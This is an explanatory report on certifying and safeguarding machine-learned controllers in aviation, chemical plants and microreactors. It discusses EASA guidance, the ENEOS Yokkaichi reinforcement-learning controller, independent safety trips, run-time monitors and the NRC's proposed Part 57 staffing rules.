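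The first issue will cover only supervised learning and networks that stay frozen in service. Developers may not use it for a component that needs a level above C. The committee says this cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also limits claims to those that testing can support. The usual limit for a failure of level C severity on a large aircraft is one in 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, 300,000 approaches without a serious error would support that figure for the runway finder. The limit one level up is one in ten million flight hours, which would take 30 million approaches to support.

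A developer might try to get around the restriction on training methods by letting one network learn by trial and error, then training a second to copy it. The second network would technically have learned from labelled examples, but the developer would still have to justify the labels, which come from a network the standard does not cover.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan of work and has no detailed list of evidence like EASA's. It calls for an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses and relies on industry standards. American applicants therefore depend more on the joint standard, and its delay leaves more for them to negotiate with FAA staff. American research on the subject also takes time to appear. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on verification methods, came out in June 2026, 21 months after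 its project ended.

EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from written facts and rules) and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). The joint committee expects to finish its own analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

| Document | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Responses to comments still pending in September 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning; Levels 1 and 2; limited criticality |
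| EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning; frozen networks; up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Plan for an incremental approach; networks that learn in service remain a research topic |

Neither the proposed rules nor the joint standard contains a criterion for deciding whether the document that governs an AI system is complete, a weakness that *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* identifies. The runway finder's developer could satisfy every requirement on its list even if it had forgotten to include closed runways, which airports mark with a large cross. Reviewers have to look for such omissions themselves.

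### Retraining and learning in service

Suppose monitoring shows that the runway finder misses runways where ploughs have cleared only a narrow strip of snow. The company adds 20,000 winter pictures and retrains the network. The new version finds snowy runways, but it may have become worse at finding pale concrete runways in a desert.

EASA wants companies to do this kind of learning away from the aircraft and to introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and unqualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports (records of known faults), so the company might be able to keep the old network in service, with a warning about snow, while it tests the new one.

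European rules divide changes to an approved design into minor and major, and an approved design company may approve minor changes itself. Retraining can look minor because the program, the camera and the purpose stay the same. A regulator should be reluctant to accept that classification unless the company has repeated the tests over the whole domain, including the conditions in which it was not trying to improve performance.

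Repeating the same test on many networks can also let a dangerous one pass by chance. Suppose a network that is too dangerous to approve has a 5 per cent chance of passing the company's final test. If the company trains and tests 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. In practice the networks would resemble one another, so the figure would differ, but picking the one that passes still makes the result less convincing. The company should report every version it tested and hold back some approaches from its developers for the final check.

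EASA does not permit networks that keep learning during operations in certified environments, and the joint standard also excludes them. If each of an airline's 200 aircraft adjusted its runway-finding network after every landing, the airline could have 200 different, untested networks by the end of the first day. A regulator could approve the learning method instead, but it would need proof that no sequence of landings could make a network behave dangerously.

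Updating offline creates a safety risk, because aircraft keep flying with a known fault while the company tests the correction. For the runway finder, the company can reduce that risk by telling pilots not to use it at snowy airports. A company would have a harder choice if pilots could not easily do without its network.

### What the evidence costs

The runway finder's developer would spend $15 million to fly 300,000 approaches specially for the test, at $50 each. That is $15,000 per aircraft if it sells 1,000 systems, but $300,000 if it sells 50. A cheaper method is to install the camera and computer on aircraft already in service and leave the pilot's display switched off. At 500 approaches a day, the company would collect all 300,000 in 600 days, provided it did not change the network during that time.

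Showing that the data have no gaps may cost even more. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* calls this "a significant engineering hurdle" when many conditions vary at once. EASA acknowledges in its 2024 guidance that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants away from trained networks and back towards AI based on written knowledge. This may be the right result when written rules are adequate, though to a developer with a good network it looks like a barrier to innovation.

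EASA responds to concerns about cost mainly through proportionality, asking for evidence in line with the risk and with how far people rely on the system. For example, an approved company may not need to qualify an AI tool that helps with its work if someone fully and independently verifies the output, but it must qualify the tool if people rely on the output without such a check. EASA also recommends early, non-binding discussions, which could keep a developer from collecting large numbers of unsuitable images.

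Evidence for a critical function is still expensive under proportionate requirements, and EASA rules out lowering safety expectations because a system uses AI. The Cockpit Association likewise rejects weaker control for anything labelled AI. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for its rules, so the rulemaking may not establish whether the benefits justify the cost. A developer who thinks the cost is unjustified could make a stronger case by estimating the cost of each item of evidence and showing what a regulator would still know without it.

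## Putting a learned controller behind a separate protection system

A chemical company can avoid much of that cost by assuming that its learned controller will sometimes be wrong and showing that separate, simpler equipment will stop the plant before a mistake does harm. The company doesn't claim that the controller is safe, so it needs strong evidence only for the simpler equipment, and engineers have decades of experience in providing that. The main example is a distillation column in Japan, although the published evidence comes almost entirely from the companies that sold and use the controller.

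### The column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which a column at its Yokkaichi plant separates from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column needs to stay steady because swings affect the product's purity. The column is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam that the company has to pay for. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the vendor, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

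Conventional automation ran much of the rest of the process. It included PID control, which moves a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to choose set points for the PID loops. In Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional methods, so they had a specific reason to try something more complicated.

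The automation company Yokogawa supplied the learned controller. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), grew out of a method for training robots at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Like the heated tank's network, it learns by reinforcement. One of its inventors said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it needs about 30 learning trials, compared with many thousands for the tank's network.

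*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm with three features that help it learn from few samples. First, it splits up the choice of action. Ten valves that can each move in five ways have 5^10, or nearly ten million, combined settings, but an algorithm that can consider each valve separately has only 50 options to evaluate. Second, it uses kernels, which estimate the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones. Third, it uses dynamic policy programming, which changes the controller's behaviour gradually so that a few misleading samples do not disrupt it. On a simulated chemical plant, the algorithm performed about as well as a leading conventional method.

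### From simulator to direct control

The project, subsidised by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR Corporation. According to Yokogawa (2022), the two companies built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then compared the controller's proposed valve settings with live data and past records, including records from periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

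For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that if the team found the controller's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they retrained it.

The companies waited until then to connect the controller to the valves. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Written rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation.

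The controller ran the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It made no off-specification product, and operators never took over. According to the case study, though, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement nevertheless lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits. The operators' calls suggest that people could follow what it was doing only after some experience, if at all.

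By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a takeover support a claim that takeovers happen no more than once every 280 hours on average, or about every 12 days. The trial was therefore good evidence that the controller could do the job but very weak evidence about rare failures.

### A year of operation and the steam saving

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, after which ENEOS formally adopted the controller. The announcement adds that the same model could stay in use after workers modified the plant during the shutdown. But the case study mentions a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and what the year of operation proves depends heavily on whether the model changed along with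 the plant.

The controller cut steam use by 40 per cent. A footnote in the 2023 announcement says the comparison is with the steam ENEOS used to maintain the liquid level when operators worked the valves by hand. The figure therefore covers one task on one column, not the whole plant. ENEOS, the customer, calculated and approved the figure, according to a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). ENEOS pays the steam bill, so it has some reason to get the number right, but it has also publicly celebrated the project as a world first. A regulator or another buyer would want the tonnes of steam used before and after, adjusted for production and weather.

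Manual control is also easier to beat than the best conventional system. The staff tried and failed to automate the valves, which is some evidence that no conventional system would have made the same saving, though an outside engineer might have succeeded.

ENEOS cut its operating costs and relieved its operators of a repetitive task without removing a control-room post. FKDPP's inventor told Hydrocarbon Processing that people still have to monitor the process, as they do with PID control.

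By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model in that time. Yokogawa had meanwhile moved on to larger installations. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated FKDPP controllers that remove acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less power.

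On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard, according to its announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Learned control has gone from a subsidised experiment to a commercial product in under five years. Future buyers may not take as much care as ENEOS did. The consultant told Chemical Processing that deployment normally takes one to two years, but some customers try to go faster.

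Their simulators may differ too. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes software that generates the simulator from two years of a plant's records. If no pump failed in those two years, the controller may never have been trained on a pump failure. Yokogawa warns on its *AI Control Learning Service* page that learning does not guarantee the best control model.

### What independence means

The standard IEC 61511 applies the general rules of IEC 61508 to protection systems in process plants. It calls such a system a safety instrumented system, which includes everything from the sensor through the logic to the shut-off valve. The owner first estimates how often each dangerous situation would arise, then works out how reliable the protection has to be. Protection with a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.001 belongs to safety integrity level 2, and each higher level lowers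 that range by a factor of ten.

The standard requires owners to keep the protection system separate enough from ordinary control that a control system fault cannot disable it. A single device normally may not serve both systems if its failure would cause a dangerous situation and also stop the protection from responding. An owner who wants to share such a device must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable.

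An interlock programmed into the ordinary control system does not count as separate protection, because it shares the control system's processors, power supply and maintenance staff. IEC 61511 lets owners claim that such an interlock reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, unless they design and manage it to the standard for protection systems. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa said that CENTUM has its own interlocks and works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. A reviewer of a similar project should ask whether the interlocks or the shutdown equipment would stop each kind of accident.

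Separate protection matters more as learned control moves into the control system itself. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that the new CENTUM function runs in the same field controllers as the PID loops. If that is right, the failure of one field controller could stop the learned controller, the loops that would replace it and some of the interlocks, though the separate shutdown system would still work.

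### A controller that strays more often

A perfectly independent protection system still fails occasionally, so the risk of an accident also depends on how often the plant needs it:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the heated tank's trip has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. If the controller lets the tank reach the trip's limit once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. The owner then installs a learned controller that uses less steam but lets the tank reach the limit once a year. Although the trip is unchanged, the accident rate rises tenfold to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years.

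| How often the controller needs the trip | Accidents if the trip fails 0.005 of the time | Failure probability needed for one accident in 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | One in 2,000 years | 0.005 |
| Once in 3 years | One in 600 years | 0.0015 |
| Once a year | One in 200 years | 0.0005 |

The owner needs a trip in the next integrity level to restore the original level of safety at one demand a year. This usually means adding sensors and valves, and the cost belongs in the business case for the learned controller.

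The plant's accident record would not show the change for a long time. With one demand a year, the trip has a 95 per cent chance of working every time for ten years. The owner would see lower steam bills and no accidents, and might conclude that the controller was safe.

Counting demands reveals it much sooner. If the true rate is one in ten years, two demands in the same year would happen by chance only about once in 200 years. An owner who sees two should stop using the controller until someone finds the cause. IEC 61511 already expects owners to compare the actual number of demands with the number assumed in the design. Alarms that sound before the process reaches the trip limit give an even earlier warning.

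Above about one demand a year, the multiplication becomes less accurate, and IEC 61511 instead counts the protection's dangerous failures per hour. This is because a trip usually fails silently, for example when a valve seizes, and stays broken until a test or a demand exposes it. A trip that seizes once a century and is tested every year is out of order for an average of half a year per century, which gives the figure of 0.005. If the controller needed the trip every day, nearly every seizure would end in an accident, but there would still be only about one seizure a century. The trip therefore limits the risk from this kind of fault, but the limit is much higher than the owner originally planned for.

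The companies have not said how many demands the Yokkaichi controller has placed on the protection system. If Sakura's four years without problems included no demands and no change of model, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most 0.75 demands a year. With the tank's trip, this would mean no more than one accident in about 270 years. Supporting a claim of at most one demand in ten years would take 30 years on one column with no demands and no change of model, or three years on ten identical columns. With the trip, that would mean no more than one accident in about 2,000 years. Without it, supporting the same accident rate would take 6,000 years of operation without an accident. Separate protection therefore leaves the owner with a claim about the controller that a fleet of plants could test.

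### Run-time monitors in aircraft

A trip shuts down the plant, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so aviation engineers use a run-time monitor instead. This is a simple, checked program that monitors the complex controller and can switch control to a trusted backup. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them that must act while the simpler controller can still recover the system.

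That last condition determines the design. Suppose a learned controller flies a delivery drone at 20 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. The backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor and switch take up to a second to react, the drone can travel another 20 metres. The monitor therefore has to trigger the switch to the backup at least 70 metres before the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind. A larger margin is safer but leaves the learned controller less of the area to fly in.

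ASTM F3269, an aviation industry standard first issued for drones in 2017, describes this arrangement in more detail. It adds a check on the data reaching the monitor and allows several recovery functions, such as climbing, turning away or landing. The developer has to show that the monitor, switch and recovery functions are reliable enough for the worst failure they must prevent, and can then provide less evidence about the complex function. This could help a company that wants to use neural networks, since the draft joint standard bars them where developers would need evidence above level C.

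American F-16 fighters have carried a comparable system since 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continuously predicts whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground. At the last moment when a crash can still be avoided, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It intervenes so late because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted ordinary low flying.

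At Yokkaichi, the operators are part of the backup for ordinary operation and would have to work the two valves by hand again. After four years they have had much less practice, and new staff may have had none. Watching the AI may have taught them something, as one told Yokogawa. Still, a company that relies on manual control as a backup should have its operators rehearse it.

### When no safe state is near

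The F-16's backup only has to pull up, but an airliner's backup that took over in mid-Atlantic would have to fly for hours and then land. If conventional software can do all that, a learned controller can still be worth using if it saves fuel. But there is no backup to take over when the network does something that only a network can do, such as finding a runway with a camera in poor visibility.

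Runaway chemical reactions pose the same difficulty on the ground. Some nuclear reactors are designed to cool themselves without pumps so that a safe state is easier to reach.

Even where a safe state exists, the protection system must reach it in time, and a new controller may shorten the time available. A Yokkaichi employee told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at once but FKDPP can. Suppose that either valve alone could raise the level in a column by 1 per cent a minute, and that the trip acts at 90 per cent and needs six minutes to stop the rise. With one valve open too far, the trip would have ten minutes to prevent an overflow, which is enough. With both open too far, it would have five, and the column would overflow. An owner who chose the trip for people working one valve at a time would have to lower its limit, make it faster, or restrict the controller to moving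 one valve at a time.

### Limits that nobody can write down

This approach suits level, temperature and pressure because an engineer can set a numerical limit and a sensor can measure the value. No such limit separates a picture of a red signal from one of a green signal. A monitor for a signal-reading train can check each detection against a map of known signals, but if the camera system detects nothing, the monitor needs another source of information to identify a missed red light. Conventional train protection gets that information directly from the signalling equipment.

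A controller can also do damage without crossing any limit. Suppose the tank's network saved steam by letting the temperature swing between 75 and 85 °C twenty times a day. The trip at 90 °C would never act, but the repeated expansion and contraction might crack a weld after a few years. An engineer could limit the number of swings, but only if she anticipated the problem. The same applies to valves that wear out from constant small movements and to impurities that build up slowly. Inspections and wear records help catch such damage, so an owner who introduces a learned controller should be slow to cut them.

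### Shared sensors

In 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were refilling a distillation column after maintenance. Its level transmitter showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the column held more than 150, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The column overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the column had no automatic protection against overfilling. An automatic shutoff using that transmitter would not have helped, because it would have received the same false reading as the operators.

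Suppose a controller's level sensor sticks at a low reading once in 20 years, and the controller responds by adding liquid to the column. A trip with its own sensor and a failure probability of 0.005 would let the column overflow once in 4,000 years. If the trip shares the controller's sensor, the column overflows once in 20 years, however good the rest of the trip is. Two separate sensors of the same make can still both clog in the same dirty liquid. If one fault in 20 affects both, that cause alone produces an overflow about once in 400 years.

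Because a learned controller can use many inputs at once, engineers training one may be more tempted to include measurements from the protection system's own sensors. The simplest rule is to leave those measurements out. If the controller needs one, the signal should pass only from the protection system to the controller, and the owner should calculate what happens when that sensor gives a false reading.

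### What the law asks of the owner

Most process plants can adopt a learned controller without a licence for it, but the owner still has legal duties. The US process safety rule applies to sites that hold listed chemicals above set amounts, or at least 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas such as butadiene. It requires a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the owner has to consider its technical basis and its effect on safety and health, and decide who must authorise it. The owner must also train affected workers before the change takes effect. A significant change to the plant also requires a safety review before start-up.

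None of this refers to AI, and the owner largely decides how thorough the analysis is. An owner installing a learned controller should at least recalculate how often the plant will need its protection system, since the existing hazard analysis assumed a different controller, and check whether the new controller can move equipment faster or in new combinations. An inspector may ask to see the analysis, but often only after an accident.

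Britain requires owners of major-hazard sites to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. At the most hazardous sites, the owner must also review the safety report before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. British and American regulators treat IEC 61511 as good practice, so an owner who departs from it should expect to justify the alternative.

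The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump of the same specification. A retrained model should not count as one, for the same reasons that make retraining more than a minor change to an aircraft. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they were building a new model and could go straight back to the old one if it didn't work. That option is useful, but the new model still needs its own review before it controls the valves, because it could make a serious mistake before anyone decides to switch back.

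Japan has gone further than most countries in giving owners specific advice. Three ministries and agencies responsible for industrial safety issued guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants in 2020, and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021) sent a revised version to local authorities as advice. The revision, summarised in the agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, clarifies how to combine AI assessment with conventional hazard studies and adds seven worked examples. The managers who arranged the Yokkaichi trial for Yokogawa and JSR had met on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They probably knew the subject as well as anyone in Japan, but JSR carried out the safety evaluation of its own trial. An owner doing the same can also commission a review from engineers who have no stake in the project, even if the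 law does not require one.

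## Licensing reactors that do not need an operator for safety

Some reactor designers can argue that nobody outside the site would receive a harmful dose even if all the operators walked away. This is a stronger claim than the one required of a chemical company, which has to show that the safety trip backing up its learned controller will work. The NRC is rebuilding its staffing rules around the designers' argument. It considers how the reactor behaves physically before it considers who or what operates the controls.

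### The fixed staffing table

A table in section 50.54(m) of the NRC's regulations has traditionally set the minimum crews for American power reactors. One operating reactor with its own control room needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Two reactors run from one control room need at least two senior operators and three operators. These minimums are the same regardless of reactor size. For the 5 MW reactor in the earlier cost example, filling four posts on every shift would take about 20 employees and add about $100 per MWh.

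The table also has no entry for a control room that runs more than two reactors. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, wanted to run twelve from one room. It tested crews on difficult scenarios in a simulator to show that they could cope, and the NRC first accepted six licensed operators for the twelve reactors, then three in 2021. NuScale showed that a company could justify its crew size by testing the crew's workload, but only as an exception to the normal rule.

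The NRC now wants to make that kind of argument routine. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a new set of rules, called Part 57, and describes the old staffing requirements as prescriptive and, in most cases, wrong for microreactors. Part 57 follows Part 53, which the NRC (2026) issued in March as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades and which is open to reactors of every type and size. The NRC finished Part 53 more than a year before its legal deadline of the end of 2027 (ANS, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*).

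Part 53 relies on risk analysis, which suits large and complicated plants. It already distinguishes plants where operators have to help limit an accident from plants where they don't, and it introduced a simpler operator licence for the second kind. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the NRC had not yet received any applications under Part 53.

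Part 57 would be quicker and narrower. An executive order required a final version by 23 November 2026, and the NRC probably missed that date. In mid-September its chairman expected final rules to keep appearing well into 2027, and *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) still listed the microreactor framework among the planned changes. On 17 November the NRC published a rule about its advisory committee that amends six parts of its regulations, but Gayed's list of the six does not include Part 57. The provisions described here therefore come from the May proposal, and the final rule may change them.

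### A reactor at a mine

Suppose a company wants to power a remote mine with a reactor that produces 15 MW of heat, enough to generate 5 MW of electricity. The core holds 3 tonnes of uranium inside 40 tonnes of graphite. These figures and the results below are illustrative.

Before the company can use Part 57, it has to show that its reactor is eligible. One of the two main criteria is a limit of 10 metric tons on the uranium, plutonium and thorium in the reactor, which the mine reactor easily meets. The other is that the most exposed person outside the site must receive less than 1 rem of radiation after a severe accident, even without taking shelter or leaving. One rem is roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The corresponding figure in the older siting rules for large reactors is 25 rem. The NRC stresses that 1 rem is a reference value for judging designs, not an acceptable exposure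 for the public.

Much of the case for leaving such a reactor alone comes down to how fast it heats up. Radioactive decay goes on producing about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. In the first ten minutes this adds up to about 12 seconds' worth of full power:

mine reactor: 15 MW × 12 s = 180 MJ

large reactor: 3,000 MW × 12 s = 36,000 MJ

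Warming 40 tonnes of hot graphite by one degree takes about 68 MJ, so the mine reactor's core would warm by less than 3 °C in ten minutes, even if no heat escaped. The large reactor has about 100 tonnes of fuel, which warms by one degree for every 30 MJ, so without cooling its fuel would warm by about 1,200 °C in the same ten minutes. Over a whole day, the mine reactor's core would warm by about 120 °C. By then it would be producing about 75 kW of heat, which air flowing past the vessel might well carry away without a pump.

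The mass of fuel is also a poor guide to how fast a core heats up. The same 3 tonnes in this calculation, run at ten times the power, would produce ten times the decay heat. The NRC chose the 10-ton limit after comparing existing and proposed designs. Large water-cooled reactors held between 69 and 154 tons and one large molten-salt design held about 43, while all the others held 9.3 or less. The limit separates the designs the agency studied, but a future design could satisfy it and still heat up quickly. The agency invited comments on replacing it with a limit on how fast the reactor would heat up if no heat escaped, which would be closer to the hazard itself.

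Eligible designs must also meet three physical requirements. Power must fall by itself when the reactor gets hotter. Highly reliable passive systems must remove the decay heat even if an earthquake or power cut disables the main cooling. The fuel and vessel must stay well below the temperatures and pressures at which they would release radioactive material. The applicant can support these claims with analysis, test programmes, prototypes or operating experience.

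### Two ways to calculate the accident

The company can choose how to calculate the dose. For a maximum hypothetical accident, it assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however improbable. For a maximum credible accident, it may leave out events it can show are unrealistic for its design. The first method takes less analysis but usually gives a higher calculated dose, which the company can offset by moving the fence further from the reactor.

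For the mine reactor, the hypothetical accident might give 0.8 rem at a fence 200 metres away, while the credible accident might justify a fence at 80 metres. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could have different boundaries and different lists of safety equipment, provided both stay below 1 rem.

The choice matters more if the company plans to use a learned controller. To leave an accident out of the credible set, an analyst has to argue that it is too unlikely to count. One such accident could involve the controller sending the worst possible command at the worst moment, and nobody has a sound figure for how often a neural network would do that. A company that assumes the severe release from the start doesn't need that figure. At a remote mine, where land is cheap, 120 metres of extra fence would probably cost far less than gathering the evidence to rule the accident out.

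### Operator-dependent and operator-independent plants

Once a design qualifies, the NRC would class the facility as operator-dependent if someone must act to keep it within the 1 rem criterion, and as operator-independent if it stays within the criterion without any operator action.

A small design change can move a plant from one class to the other. Suppose the air passage that cools the mine reactor has a shutter, and somebody must open it within eight hours of a power failure to keep the dose below 1 rem. The plant is operator-dependent, even if opening the shutter is easy. If the company instead fits a shutter that electricity holds closed and gravity opens, it opens when the power fails, and the plant can become operator-independent. The shutter's reliability then matters more, because nobody is there to open it if it sticks. The dose analysis assumes that any one piece of safety equipment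 may fail, so the company would probably need a second air passage as well.

The class determines how the NRC treats the people at the controls:

| | Operator-dependent | Operator-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator individually | A general licence covers qualified operators, with no individual application |
| Training programme | Needs NRC approval | Needs no approval, but the NRC can inspect it |
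| Examinations | The NRC approves the method, decides on each licence and may give the examination itself | The NRC approves the method and the company examines its own staff |
| Medical examination | Required | Not required |

The company would have to report the names of its generally licensed operators each year, and the NRC could bar an individual. The agency cannot abolish operator licences, because the Atomic Energy Act requires one for anybody who manipulates a reactor's controls. Developers had also asked for general licences covering entire reactors, or for some small reactors to fall outside the Act's definition of a "utilization facility". The NRC rejected both requests, concluding that the Act allows general licences only for specially designed components and that any chain reaction can threaten public safety if people control it badly.

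Operators at operator-independent plants would still have to be able to shut the reactor down by hand immediately, and in an emergency they could depart from the licence conditions to protect the public, although the classification suggests they will never need either power. The NRC explains that it cannot predict every situation a plant might face. Keeping these powers is a sensible precaution against errors in the NRC's classification, since the designer's analysis covers only the accidents the designer considered.

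The classification depends on whether people must do something, so it also leaves out mistakes that might endanger a plant that needs nothing from its operators. An operator might turn the wrong control, or a maintenance worker might leave both air passages blocked.

The NRC accounts for such mistakes elsewhere in the proposal, though not very clearly. A company could write its own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers drugs, alcohol and fatigue, if its reactor needs no operator action to stay within the dose criterion "or" if no credible operator or maintenance error could cause a dose above it. Read literally, either condition is enough, so a plant where a drunk technician could cause a large release might qualify because it needs no operator action. The control room provision applies the stricter requirement if operators have to act or if their errors could cause a dose above the criterion,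 so a plant must meet both conditions to avoid it. The final rule should require both conditions throughout.

### Staffing, remote control and load following

Part 57 would replace the fixed table with a staffing plan for each plant. The NRC would have to approve the plan, which the company would have to support with human factors engineering, the study of what people can reliably notice and do. The approved plan would become part of the licence, so the company would need a licence amendment to change it, even to cut staff after a few years of safe operation.

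The mine company might propose a control centre in a distant city, where one operator watches ten identical reactors. The proposed definition of a control room allows this. On the earlier assumptions, staffing one seat day and night costs about $1 million a year, or $100,000 per reactor, which is about $2.50 per MWh instead of $100. A fault that stops several reactors at once is the difficult case for this plan. One operator could not cope if each reactor needed attention within ten minutes, but she can take them in turn if all ten can safely be left for days. The physical argument about heat therefore also supports sharing one operator among the reactors.

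Part 57 distinguishes remote operation from remote monitoring, in which people off site only see the reactor's data. Remote operation makes the required manual shutdown harder to provide, since a broken satellite link would block the command. The company could solve this with a watchdog that shuts the reactor down if the signal from the control centre disappears. But that would cause needless shutdowns when bad weather interrupts the signal, and at a mine with no other power supply, a shutdown has dangers of its own.

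The NRC's proposal uses an unusual definition of autonomous operation, in which a plant carries out its functions without relying on human intervention, external commands or "active control system input". Read literally, the definition excludes a reactor that needs a neural network to keep adjusting its controls, because that reactor relies on an active control system. It fits a reactor that regulates itself through its own physics. Applicants would have to describe the design features behind any remote or autonomous operation. The agency asked the public for views on both, so this part of the proposal may well change.

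Small and distant crews create problems that a large plant doesn't have. The NRC cites research showing that close, isolated groups can become reluctant to challenge unsafe practices, and suggests that outsiders could observe the crew by video. Random drug tests also become easier to predict when only three people are eligible, so the agency would require such sites to pool their workers with other companies' for testing. Limits on working hours would extend to staff at remote centres. If nobody works on site and the reactor uses more highly enriched fuel, the company would have to inventory the fuel at least every six months instead of every twelve. The NRC doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at any of these plants.

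Part 57 would also permit load following, in which the plant automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal. Existing rules forbid this. The mine needs 5 MW when its hoists are running and 2 MW when they are idle, so without load following, the reactor would waste heat for much of the day or need an operator to adjust it constantly.

A faulty or malicious signal could now change the reactor's power, so the NRC would require measures to stop demand for power from endangering the reactor. These could be automated controls, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in at once. The mine company would presumably choose automatic equipment, since paying for continuous supervision would use up most of the saving. It could limit how fast the power may change and install a separate trip that shuts the reactor down if its output reaches,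 say, 16 MW of heat. As with the heated tank, constant swings within those limits could still wear out components.

### What the rule would save

The savings estimate quoted earlier, $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, looks like a range of uncertainty, but the NRC obtained both figures from the same forecast. The lower one discounts future savings at 7 per cent a year and the higher one at 3 per cent. The gap between them shows how distant the savings are. If they all arrived in a single year, t years from now, then

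(1.07 / 1.03)^t = 11.84 / 3.76

which gives a t of about 30. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on companies building many reactors over several decades, and the agency acknowledges that the savings grow with the number of applicants. The lack of applications under Part 53 is a reason for caution about that forecast.

The first few developers would mainly save time. The NRC expects to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, if nothing outside its control causes delay. A company could license one design for many sites, and later applicants could rely on the agency's earlier decisions. For urgent projects that need little construction, a reactor might start within days of the company choosing a site.

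Before the agency wrote the proposal, supporters of this approach told it that reactors with low accident doses should have rules like those for research reactors. There is some support for the comparison, since research reactors of up to tens of megawatts have run for decades, some of them in cities. But operators attend those reactors while they run, so their record provides little evidence about a reactor that nobody attends.

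The strongest objection is that the proposal would remove other safeguards along with the operators. Plants would have no emergency planning zone, the surrounding area where authorities prepare protective measures in advance. According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a permit could cover large geographical areas, including population centres. All these concessions rest on the same dose calculation. If it is wrong, for example because the fuel retains less radioactive material than the designer thought, the plant would have fewer staff, no planning zone and closer neighbours at the same time. The 10-ton limit is partly meant as a safeguard against such an error. Public comments on the proposal closed on 15 June 2026.

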